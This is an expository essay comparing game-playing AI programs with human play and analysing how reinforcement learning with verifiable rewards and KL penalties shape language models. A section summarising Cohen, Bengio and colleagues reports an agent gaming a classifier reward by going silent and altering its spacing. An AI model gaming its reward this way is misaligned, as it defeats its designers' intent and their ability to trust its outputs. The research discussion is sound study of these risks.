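By October 2017, professionals were copying AlphaGo's openings in tournaments. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) cites the three-three invasion and calls it unfamiliar, although Silver and colleagues call it common in professional play. The descriptions probably differ because professionals knew the invasion well, but not as an opening move. Nextgov also reports that these experiments had not yet led to clear wins, perhaps because players didn't know how to follow them up.

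Shin and colleagues used their records of professional games to measure what happened over a longer period. They scored the quality of each move by comparing it with KataGo's choice in the same position:

quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo gives its own move a 55% chance of winning and the professional's move 52%, the professional scores 97%. The Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of a game's first unprecedented move, so a game whose first unprecedented move is move 10 scores 50.

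The quality of professional moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the arrival of other superhuman programs in 2017. Novelty had been slowly falling, as one would expect, because the more games are on record, the longer a new game takes to become unique. After 2016 it jumped, which means players were leaving known sequences earlier.

Shin and colleagues then compared the two measures, allowing for differences between players and between stages of the game. Before the programs appeared, the move that broke with precedent was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, these new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so the new moves were still slightly worse, by about 0.09 points.

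The simplest explanation would be that professionals memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues ran five tests of this:

- Quality also rose among the human moves that differed from KataGo's choice.
- It rose in moves 21 to 50, after nearly every game has left known sequences.
- It rose in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's line, where a memorised sequence would be no help.
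- New moves came earlier even when they were not the ones KataGo would have chosen.
- The rise in novelty hardly changed when they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, as if those games had been played before 2016.

Together these tests make pure memorisation unlikely, though some are weaker than they look. A player who memorised a program's second choice, or the favourite move of a different program, would count as having differed from KataGo. If each added game contributed its first 60 moves, the 600,000 moves come from only about 10,000 games, probably a small part of what professionals have studied at home. Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, and leave open whether novelty caused the improvement. But players' better replies to unexpected moves suggest that they had learned something general about the game, which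 they did not yet seem to have done in 2017.

The moves humans are likely to play change as they learn from Go programs. Silver says that the fifth-line shoulder hit is now part of Go knowledge, and that top players study AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences and use them in competition. An interview in Communications of the ACM mentions several books on how people should use AlphaGo's strategies. A network trained to imitate games from 2021 would probably give move 37 a much higher probability than 1 in 10,000, so any claim that a strategy lies outside human play has to specify a year.

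The strongest players may not be hopelessly far behind the programs either. In *go lives*, Lantz describes a match against KataGo in which Shin Jinseo, the top human player, received a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move. He lost the first game and won the next two.

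## Where other game programs depart from human play and where they agree with it

A self-taught program changed how people play backgammon more than twenty years before AlphaGo Zero. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the program, a neural network that learned to judge positions by playing against itself. After each move, training shifted the network's previous estimate of who would win towards its new estimate, and at the end of the game, towards the actual result.

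At the time, experts played several opening rolls by "slotting". They moved a single piece onto a valuable point, where the opponent might hit it and send it back to the start, and hoped to cover it with a second piece next turn. TD-Gammon rated separating its two rearmost pieces as the better move. Tournament players largely switched to that move.

### Habits that nobody had tested

Experts probably kept slotting for so long because luck with the dice makes small differences hard to notice. If one opening wins 51% of games and another wins 50%, a player would need about 20,000 games with each to detect the gap reliably. That is more than any person will play, though a computer can do it.

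Poker experts also avoided betting more than the pot, which was another untested habit. Noam Brown, who led the work on Libratus, says in Dharna and colleagues' collection that people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200, and experts holding the second-best possible hand might think for five minutes about whether to call. At the end of each day, Brown's team gave the experts a log of every hand the program had held. They still lost, so Libratus probably didn't win by surprise alone.

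A huge bet works only with the right mixture of strong hands and bluffs, which the bad players known for overbets had not found. Suppose the opponent's hand beats every bluff and loses to every strong hand. If the pot is *P* and the bet is *B*, calling wins *P* + *B* against a bluff and loses *B* against a strong hand. Calling and folding are therefore equally good for the opponent when bluffs make up *B* / (*P* + 2*B*) of the bets. For a $100 bet into a $100 pot, that share is one third. For a $10,000 bet into the same pot, it is just under one half, so the bettor can bluff almost as often as they bet a strong hand.

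Libratus computed its strategy by regret minimisation, which doesn't need a neural network, although Dharna and colleagues call the program neural-network-based. A program using regret minimisation plays against itself and keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the program's actual play. This total is the action's regret. In the simplest version, the program then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If a small bet has a regret of 10, a pot-sized bet 30 and an overbet 60, the program overbets 60% of the time.

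Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) explain in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* that the average of these mixtures approaches an equilibrium in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Libratus is therefore evidence that optimising through self-play can lead away from human habits, but it is weak evidence about neural networks in particular.

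Brown and Tuomas Sandholm later built Pluribus, which learned through self-play and beat professionals at six-player poker. They reported that its play confirmed the usual advice against "limping" (entering a hand by only matching the minimum bet) for every player except the one in the small blind seat. But Pluribus went against conventional wisdom by "donk betting" far more often than professionals do. A donk bet opens a new round of betting when the player ended the previous round with a call.

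### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

In chess, AlphaZero learned much of what people already knew through self-play. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts in the program's neural network, which had never seen a human game.

They took up to 100,000 positions from human games and used ordinary software to label each one with a concept, such as whether the opponent threatens checkmate. They then fitted a simple linear formula, or probe, to predict the label from the activity in one layer of the network, and tested it on 30,000 other positions. A formula this simple can't compute much about chess, so if its predictions are accurate, the network has probably already computed most of what is needed to identify the concept.

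Many probes succeeded. One accounted for over 75% of the variation in position scores from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written rules. Others accurately detected threats of checkmate and chances to capture the queen. McGrath and colleagues also estimated how much each type of piece contributed to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. These values settled close to those beginners learn from books.

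However, a probe can find only concepts that people have already named and programmed, and it can't distinguish a concept from something that usually accompanies it. The probes also failed on several concepts involving pawns. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later found features in AlphaZero's games that do not appear in human games. AlphaZero can therefore share most human concepts and still have others of its own.

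AlphaZero also reached its openings by a different route from people, who started with one favourite first move and added others over time. It started with all twenty possible first moves and discarded the bad ones. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of White's first moves in bits, where 1 bit is an even choice between two moves and 4.32 bits is an even choice among all twenty. Recorded human games before 1800 had only 0.33 bits of variety, because nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn. By the end of the twentieth century, top players had reached 1.87 bits. AlphaZero started at 4.32 bits and narrowed to between 2.76 and 3.02 in three training runs.

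Some of AlphaZero's preferences depended on chance. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, Black has two main replies on the third move. Two of four training runs gave the Berlin defence about 90% of their probability, and the other two gave nearly as much to the older reply. Chess players had long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two.

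### How often chess programs match human moves

AlphaGo Zero's network matched about half of professional Go moves, but it was hard to tell whether that was low without knowing how well anything could predict them. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, provide a better comparison for chess. They collected Lichess games between players of similar rating, from 1100 (weak amateurs) to 1900 (fairly strong amateurs). They made a test set of about 500,000 positions for each of nine rating bands, leaving out the first ten moves of each game (five per player) because people often play these from memory.

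Researchers tested Leela, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, at different stages of its self-play training. They also trained nine models called Maia to imitate human players, each on 12 million games from one rating band.

| Program | Share of human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, various search depths | 33–41% |
| Leela, weakest version tested | at most 26% |
| Leela, middling version (rated 2700 on Leela's own scale) | about 40% at every human rating |
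| Leela, strongest version tested | at most 46% |
| Maia, each model at its best rating band | 51–53% |

The Maia models provide a benchmark for how predictable the players were. Even a network trained on 12 million games by players of the same strength failed to predict nearly half their moves, partly because different people play different moves in the same position. By comparison, the strongest Leela version's 46% match rate is fairly high, and Leela learned without seeing human games.

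Leela also became more like human players as it got stronger. The strongest Leela version matched the Maia model of 1900-rated players on 63% of moves but matched the deepest-searching Stockfish on only 47%, even though Leela and Stockfish are both far stronger than people.

However, Leela didn't play like a person of any particular strength. The 2700 version matched the moves of weak and strong players equally often, whereas each Maia model was best at matching players near the rating it was trained on. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let Maia models look ahead briefly before choosing a move, the models became 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate at predicting human moves, which supports the idea that calculation alone can make play less human.

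### Conventions in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. One player's unit can support another player's attack, but the support order has to match the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk, so they have to guess each other's intentions from their moves.

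Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy from scratch by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, it scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, they tested one copy of DORA against six copies of another program. The main opponent, SearchBot, had learned from human games. A player as good as the other six would average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%.

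| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| Agent improved by self-play from a human-trained start | SearchBot | 36.3% |

Weakness alone doesn't explain DORA's 11%, because SearchBot should then have done well among six DORAs, and it did terribly. The comparison between two training runs of the same method is stronger evidence. A single agent from either run did badly among six from the other (7.5% one way and 3.2% the other). Most likely, each run settled on its own conventions about who supports whom and where to attack. Several conventions can work equally well, but only if everyone follows the same one, as with driving on the left or the right.

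Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tried to keep self-play close to human conventions. They first trained a policy τ to imitate people. Their agent, Diplodocus, then learned while its planning maximised

expected score − λ × Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*) / τ(*a*))

where π is the new policy. The sum, called the KL divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The second term is therefore a KL penalty, a cost for leaving human play, and λ sets its size.

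The penalty makes unusual actions less likely but does not forbid them. At the optimum, an action's probability is proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ), where *Q*(*a*) is its expected score. Suppose people choose one set of orders 10,000 times as often as another. The rare orders become equally likely only if their expected score is higher by λ × ln(10,000), or about 9.2λ. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the required advantage is nearly the whole value of a game (0.92) when λ is 0.1, but less than a thousandth of it when λ is 0.0001.

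To predict what every player might do, Diplodocus draws λ from values between 0.0001 and 0.1, so it models many of its opponents as playing in a fairly human way. It then chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001, except on the first turn, so it can depart from human play for even a small gain.

In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, each game had one agent and six human players. The humans knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo rating, and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error were too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans.

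Experts who reviewed the games anonymously criticised DORA harshly. One called its opening as Russia "bonkers" and said it did not account for vindictiveness, because it kept playing as if a neighbour would not attack. DORA had trained only against copies of itself, so nothing in its training taught it that people hold grudges.

In the same work, Bakhtin and colleagues found that an agent first trained to imitate people still drifted away from human play during self-play without a penalty for doing so. Diplodocus, which was trained with such a penalty, kept most of its ability to predict human moves.

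Even so, Diplodocus found strategies that experienced players avoid. Markus Zijlstra, an expert who worked on a related program, told Dharna and colleagues that it played Germany, traditionally an army-based power, mainly with fleets. This left Germany open to attack by France, but most French players did not attack because they saw no threat in a German navy. In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its entire homeland, so it could no longer build units. It later recaptured the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

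Experts disagreed about whether this style was good. Of the three who reviewed the tournament, two thought one version of Diplodocus exceptional or very strong, while the third called it very weak and complained that it abandoned its own position for "questionable adventures". Zijlstra suspects that the fleet opening would raise his average score, but he won't play it in full because he hates throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in. Training rewarded Diplodocus only for its average score, so people may have thought of some of its strategies but avoided them because they wanted consistent results.

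### Strategies that are too rare to find by chance

In StarCraft II, a computer war game, DeepMind's AlphaStar needed human games to find good strategies. A player gathers resources, constructs buildings in a certain order and commands many units at once. A plan to attack with aircraft works only after a long series of correct steps. A program early in training that completes only half of them has wasted resources and will probably lose, so training makes those steps less likely before the program has ever carried out the whole plan.

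DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human players, then penalised it for straying too far from their play. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, developers have typically used such penalties to help a program explore and learn from fewer games, whereas they used one in Diplodocus to help it cooperate with people. Human games give AlphaStar complete plans to improve, but they also make it more likely to improve those plans than to find completely different ones.

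Diplomacy has a similar problem, since a turn often allows more than 10²⁰ sets of orders. In their work on DORA, Bakhtin and colleagues show a position where only two sets of orders let Austria dislodge a crucial French unit. A player choosing at random would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA searched for good orders without using human games. It took orders it already rated highly, changed those of a few neighbouring units at random, and kept the best result. In the two-player game, this raised its rating from 927 to 1,023 Elo, while trying completely random orders raised it only to 956. Good orders tend to resemble other good orders, so a program that searches near them can do without human examples, at least in Diplomacy.

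### When to expect a departure

Game programs can depart from human play because their reward is exact and easy to compute. *Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon* points out that board games have clear-cut measures of performance and that a computer can easily simulate the rules and determine the winner. A program can therefore try an unpopular move thousands of times and learn whether it works.

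In self-play, a program's opponent improves along with it, and this may matter more than the learning algorithm. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair started with a network whose roughly 4,000 weights were all zero. They turned it into a competitive backgammon player without reinforcement learning, using simple hill-climbing, which tries small changes and keeps the ones that help.

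AlphaZero had an exact reward and self-play in chess, yet it arrived at conventional piece values and familiar openings. How far a program departs from human play also depends on how well people have tested their habits. Chess players can check their ideas against five centuries of recorded games and, more recently, strong programs. Lichess lets its users analyze games with Stockfish, so Leela and human players may agree partly because the humans had learned from programs. Backgammon players had no comparable way to test slotting before TD-Gammon, and poker professionals had dismissed overbets because of who made them.

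When several conventions work equally well, self-play can also depart from human practice without improving on it. This doesn't matter much in chess, because a player who chooses the Berlin defence doesn't need the opponent's cooperation. But it made DORA do badly in seven-player Diplomacy, though the same method had beaten top players in the two-player game. Having several workable conventions also makes the outcome of training hard to predict, since someone who had studied one DORA run closely could not have relied on the next one to follow the same conventions.

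## How reinforcement learning changes a model that starts from human text

Like AlphaStar, a language model starts from human examples, and that start affects which answers it produces for training to reward. In each round of RLVR, a checker scores a group of the model's answers to a problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, samples answers to each problem in groups of 16. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that a group contains at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. In the other 98.4% of groups, every answer fails and the model learns nothing from the problem. When exactly one of the 16 answers succeeds, training reinforces it strongly, because the GRPO formula gives it an advantage of +3.87, against −0.26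 for each failure.

Groups in which every answer is right are equally useless, and they became more common as DAPO's model improved. DAPO therefore discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until every problem in the batch has both right and wrong answers. Of DAPO's changes to plain GRPO, this one came with the largest gain, from 42% to 50% on the AIME mathematics competition. But the filter also discards the problems the model cannot yet solve, where a new strategy would be most useful.

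Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how quickly a success probability *s* grows on average when the checker makes no mistakes:

rate of change of *s* = η × *s*^(3/2) × (1 − *s*)^(3/2)

where η is the learning rate. Growth is fastest when the model succeeds half the time, and about 4,000 times slower when it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. If *s* is exactly zero, it stays there. Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR can reweight the reasoning already present in a base model but cannot reliably take it further.

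A language model's probabilities are never exactly zero, though, so the obstacle is time. The formula implies that a solution a million times rarer takes about a thousand times as long to become common. This estimate is optimistic because the formula describes an average over infinitely many samples. With groups of 16, a solution with a probability of one in a billion would first appear after about 60 million groups.

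Training also favours familiar solutions over strange ones that are just as correct. Rad and colleagues find that when several kinds of correct answer compete, the one that was most probable at the start eventually takes over. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows why by analysing a model choosing a single token. In that analysis, the expected push on an option is proportional to how often the model already picks it. If the model uses a familiar method 20% of the time and a bizarre one 1% of the time, and both always work and earn the same reward, the familiar method gets a push 20 times as large.

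### What a KL penalty allows

Developers often give language models a KL penalty like the one in Diplodocus, usually with a frozen copy of the model they started with as the reference policy. Training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

where β sets the size of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. At the optimum, no small shift of probability between answers can improve the total. For every answer *y* with reward *R*(*y*), this requires

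*R*(*y*) − β × (log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)) + 1) + constant = 0

where π₀ is the starting policy and π the new one. Solving for π gives

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β)

Diplodocus chose its orders by the same rule. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0 and β is 0.1, the weight of every correct answer is multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. The results below assume all the other answers are wrong.

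| Starting probability of a correct solution | At the optimum, β = 0.1 | At the optimum, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 33% |

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. If the KL penalty has weight β = 0.1, a reward of 1 is then strong enough evidence to overcome odds of a hundred to one against a solution, but not a billion to one.

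The penalty also preserves some unusual solutions. Two correct answers get the same factor, so a familiar method that started 20 times as common as a bizarre one is still 20 times as common at the optimum. Without the penalty, the familiar method would tend to displace the bizarre one.

The value of β has a large effect because it sits inside an exponential. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, uses 0.1. *Euston* (2026), which trains a model not to go along with false mathematical claims, uses 0.001. In the formula, a β of 0.001 would multiply a correct answer's weight by e¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to make almost any correct solution dominant. Real training settings do not translate exactly into the formula, because GRPO uses normalised advantages instead of raw rewards, and some recipes average the penalty over the tokens of an answer, which greatly reduces the penalty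 on a long answer for departing from the starting model.

### Coverage and the cost of finding a solution

The optimum is where training would end if it could find every good answer. With a β of 0.001, a model at the optimum would almost certainly write a solution that the starting model had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing, but the model might never write that solution during training. So coverage, the probability that the starting model gives to successful solutions, matters even when the penalty has little effect.

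*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves a version of this. It defines a coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio, over all answers, of an answer's probability under the best penalised policy to its probability under the base model. If the best policy would write a certain proof half the time and the base model would write it once in a billion attempts, the coefficient is at least 500 million. The coefficient is roughly the number of answers someone would have to draw from the base model before seeing a good one by chance.

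The theorem applies to any algorithm that learns by sampling from the base model or from adjusted versions of it. Unless the algorithm checks a sizeable fraction of all possible answers, the number of samples it needs can be as large as the smaller of the coverage coefficient and exp(maximum reward/β). In the proof, a single good answer is hidden among poor ones. The algorithm can sample from the base model until it finds the answer, or it can try different parameter settings until one makes the answer likely. The number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

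Cleverer exploration can reduce how many of a model's answers need checking, though the model still has to write them all. Foster and colleagues present an algorithm that draws many answers from the base model but sends one to the checker only if it differs enough from those already checked. This saves a lot of work when a person has to grade each answer, but very little when a program compares two integers.

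The theorem describes the worst case in a simplified model that corresponds roughly to training only a network's last layer. It also assumes the algorithm has no information about where the good answer is. Real problems usually contain some, because a technique that works on one integral often works on another.

Foster and colleagues also show how a solution can be very improbable as a whole and still be fairly easy to learn. Suppose a proof needs 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, provided the earlier ones were right. The whole proof then has a probability of about one in a billion, but no single step is hard to find. They give an algorithm that can restart from partial answers and learns the last step first, then the one before it, and so on. The computation it needs depends on the coverage of single steps. It also needs extra assumptions about what the model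 can represent, and they call it a proof of concept. Plain GRPO samples whole answers instead of restarting from partial ones, and it gives every token in an answer the same credit.

### How AlphaGo Zero's training differs

| | AlphaGo Zero | RLVR as in DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random play | A base model trained on human text |
| Search during training | 1,600 simulations before each move | None |
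| Source of new problems | Games against its own best version | A fixed set of 17,000 problems |
| Possible actions | At most 362 per turn | Many thousands of tokens, at each of up to 20,480 steps |
| Reward | The result of the game | Whether the final integer matches |

AlphaGo Master also began with human examples and still surpassed every human player, so the starting policy probably isn't the decisive difference. But Master used search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone, and the network learned to imitate them, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can only reinforce what the model itself writes.

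Self-play also keeps the difficulty about right. Every game of Go has a winner, so a model playing an opponent of equal strength wins about half the time, which is the success rate at which Rad and colleagues' formula predicts the fastest learning. With a fixed set of problems, by contrast, some become too easy to teach the model anything as it improves, while others remain too hard.

A base model gives nearly all its probability to a handful of sensible tokens at each step, so it never has to search the whole vocabulary. The number of possible actions therefore matters less than it seems to. But starting from human text also limits the range of what the model tries.

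DAPO's reward is about as exact as the result of a Go game, but only because its problems have integer answers. Its developers had a language model rewrite problems to make this so. For example, a problem whose answer had the form (*a* + √*b*)/*c* would ask for *a* + *b* + *c* instead. Checking a final answer this way can't establish whether a proof is sound. For programming, the checker is usually a set of tests, which can pass a wrong program or fail a correct one.

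Rad and colleagues find that training tolerates a surprising amount of error in the checker. The direction and speed of learning depend on the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If it accepts 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones, the difference is 0.6, and training should still improve the model, but more slowly. They added artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python, and its accuracy rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative. Their formula assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted. If a checker always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer, training can reinforce that kind, even if the checker is good on average.

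### How small steps could add up

The limits on coverage apply to the model at the start of training, but each update slightly changes the model that produces the answers. Suppose a hard problem needs two tricks, and the base model uses each one once in 1,000 attempts. It would solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so training on that problem alone would be nearly hopeless. But if the training set includes easier problems that need only one of the tricks, 1.6% of the groups of 16 attempts on those problems contain a success. Once training has raised the probability of using each trick to one half, the model solves the hard problem a quarter of the time.

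The final model reliably does what the first one almost never did, and nobody had to draw a million samples to get there. The example assumes that the tricks carry over from one problem to another and that the training set includes suitable intermediate problems. Researchers have used pass@k comparisons and specially built tasks to study whether real models learn this way.

Yao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their analysis of a single choice. Early in training, the model mostly picks familiar options that are fairly good, and the probability of a better but rare option barely changes or even falls. Later, the familiar option's probability has little room left to grow. If the model then samples the rare option, its reward is above the group's average and its probability starts to rise. This happens only if the rare option is better, for example if it succeeds 95% of the time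 and the familiar one 60%. When both always succeed, the familiar one keeps its lead. The analysis leaves out the KL penalty and clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much each update can change a probability.

Clipping limits how fast the model changes, while the KL penalty discourages it from moving far from the starting model. This is because, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains, clipping compares the new policy with the one that generated the current group of answers, and the KL penalty compares it with the frozen starting model.

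Clipping restricts rare tokens the most. With the usual setting, the training objective doesn't reward raising a token's probability by more than 20% in one update, so a token at 0.01 stops at 0.012, while one at 0.9 can reach 1. DAPO raises the limit to 28% because the answers in some groups had become nearly identical under the 20% limit. But even 20% increases compound, and 22 of them would take a token from 0.01 to over 0.5. Finding a rare success in the first place is usually a much bigger obstacle than clipping.

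Many recent recipes have weakened or removed the limit on distance:

- DAPO drops the KL penalty because a model learning to write long reasoning has to move far from where it began anyway.
- *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on one of DeepSeek's models, finds that a weak penalty or none at all can give better results in mathematics, while other subjects benefit from different strengths.
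- *TACLer* (2026) removes the penalty to "unlock the full potential" of the model.
- *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removes it for a more mundane reason. The reference model did not fit in the memory of the two GPUs available.

Other recipes keep the KL penalty. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without one collapsed when rewards were sparse, with errors rising during training. But those models started from scratch, and the penalty compared each new policy with the one that had just produced the answers, so the collapse is evidence for taking small steps rather than for staying near a model of human text. These recipes show that RLVR can work without a constraint that keeps the model close to its base model, but they don't show how common each choice is, especially at companies that keep their methods secret.

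### Whether a KL penalty keeps behaviour human-like

Some developers who keep the penalty expect it to prevent strange behaviour. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for catalyst research, uses it to guard against degraded language and "exploitative outputs". In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that such a penalty is unreliable because it keeps the system close to a model that predicts trusted people, rather than to the people themselves.

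Their argument begins with a property of the KL divergence. Suppose trusted people never take a certain action, and a base model trained to imitate them gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The model imitates them very well, since the divergence of the people from the model is only about 0.001. An agent that behaves exactly like the model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because the agent sometimes does something they never do. Reinforcement learning can then select for such actions if they earn a reward.

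A careful imitator can't avoid leaving these openings, because it has to allow for behaviour that its data don't rule out. Cohen and colleagues make this precise with Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computer program that could have generated its data and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts people well, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then does whatever maximises reward. Past data fit both programs equally well. If the variant is 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the original's weight, and that ratio stays the same until the event occurs.

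An agent can wait for the event and then act like the variant. The total KL divergence is at most the logarithm of a million, about 14 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), however long the agent continues. More data about people hardly helps, because there are always simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. This is dangerous if the reward differs from what the designers want, because the agent may then get nearly the maximum reward in a way they would never accept.

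Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral wrote the student's lines in a conversation, and an agent trained from the same model wrote the teacher's. An automatic classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the agent's reward. The agent had a fixed KL budget for each 256-token episode. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in one episode out of 22,000.

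With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing so that more replies would fit into the episode. It used much of its budget to establish the silence. After that, the base model assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only part of the time.

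A budget of 20 nats averages less than 0.08 nats per token, so a developer who looked only at the average might think the agent had barely changed. GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's transcripts to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and rated the base model's more complex or unpredictable 96% of the time. In this case, reinforcement learning moved the agent away from ordinary human conversation and made its behaviour easier to predict.

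The experiment is good evidence that a small KL budget allows odd behaviour, but weaker evidence that the base model had overestimated how often people behave this way. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing, but they didn't count how many do. Internet text may include many transcripts with missing lines, and Mixtral could have learned the pattern from those. The reward was also unusually easy to exploit because it gave half marks for silence, which no mathematics checker does. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test another part of their theory, that strategies with nearly maximal reward tend to be simple. They also acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is not a realistic learning algorithm.

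Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from diverging from a base model. Where developers have since dropped the penalty, the paper's warning about relying on it no longer applies, but the models also lose any protection it gave.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It considers every explanation of human behaviour that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one of these explanations implies that people would never take an action, the imitator gives that action zero probability. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. With high probability, an agent close to this imitator is at least as close to the people it imitates. Nobody yet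 knows how to build a practical version for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues also concede that any KL penalty meant to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could limit how far a system surpasses people.

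## Does training add solvable problems or only make success more frequent

Suppose a base model solves each problem in a set on 2% of attempts. After RLVR, it solves 70% of the problems on 90% of attempts and never solves the other 30%. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 2% to 63%, but it can now solve fewer of the problems.

Researchers study this trade-off with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. In the example, pass@k is 1 − 0.98ᵏ before training and 0.7 × (1 − 0.1ᵏ) after.

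| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 63% |
| 8 | 15% | 70% |
| 60 | 70% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

The curves cross at about 60 attempts. The trained model is much more useful to anyone who wants one answer. But if real models behave like this, RLVR has only made success more frequent on problems the base model could already solve, and the trained model can no longer solve some of them. If training had led to discovery, the trained model would solve problems that the base model misses even after a great many attempts.

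Drawing exactly *k* answers and checking whether any is right gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore draw a larger number *n*, count the *c* correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 answers are correct and *k* is 3, it is 56/120, so the estimate is 53%. Treating the observed success rate of 20% as the true one would give 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and this shortcut comes out too low on average. When *n* equals *k*, the formula simply gives 1 if any answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

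### The crossing curves

Yue and colleagues compared trained models with the models they started from in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models and versions of them that other researchers had trained by RLVR. For programming and visual reasoning, the starting models had already had some further training, such as in following instructions. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples. The largest *k* was 128 for some sets of problems and 1,024 for the small competition sets.

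The trained models did better on single attempts. Two that were especially strong on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, scored nearly 30 points higher than their base models with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts per problem rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models matched and then outscored the trained ones. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

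The base models also solved nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems at least once. Its trained counterpart solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

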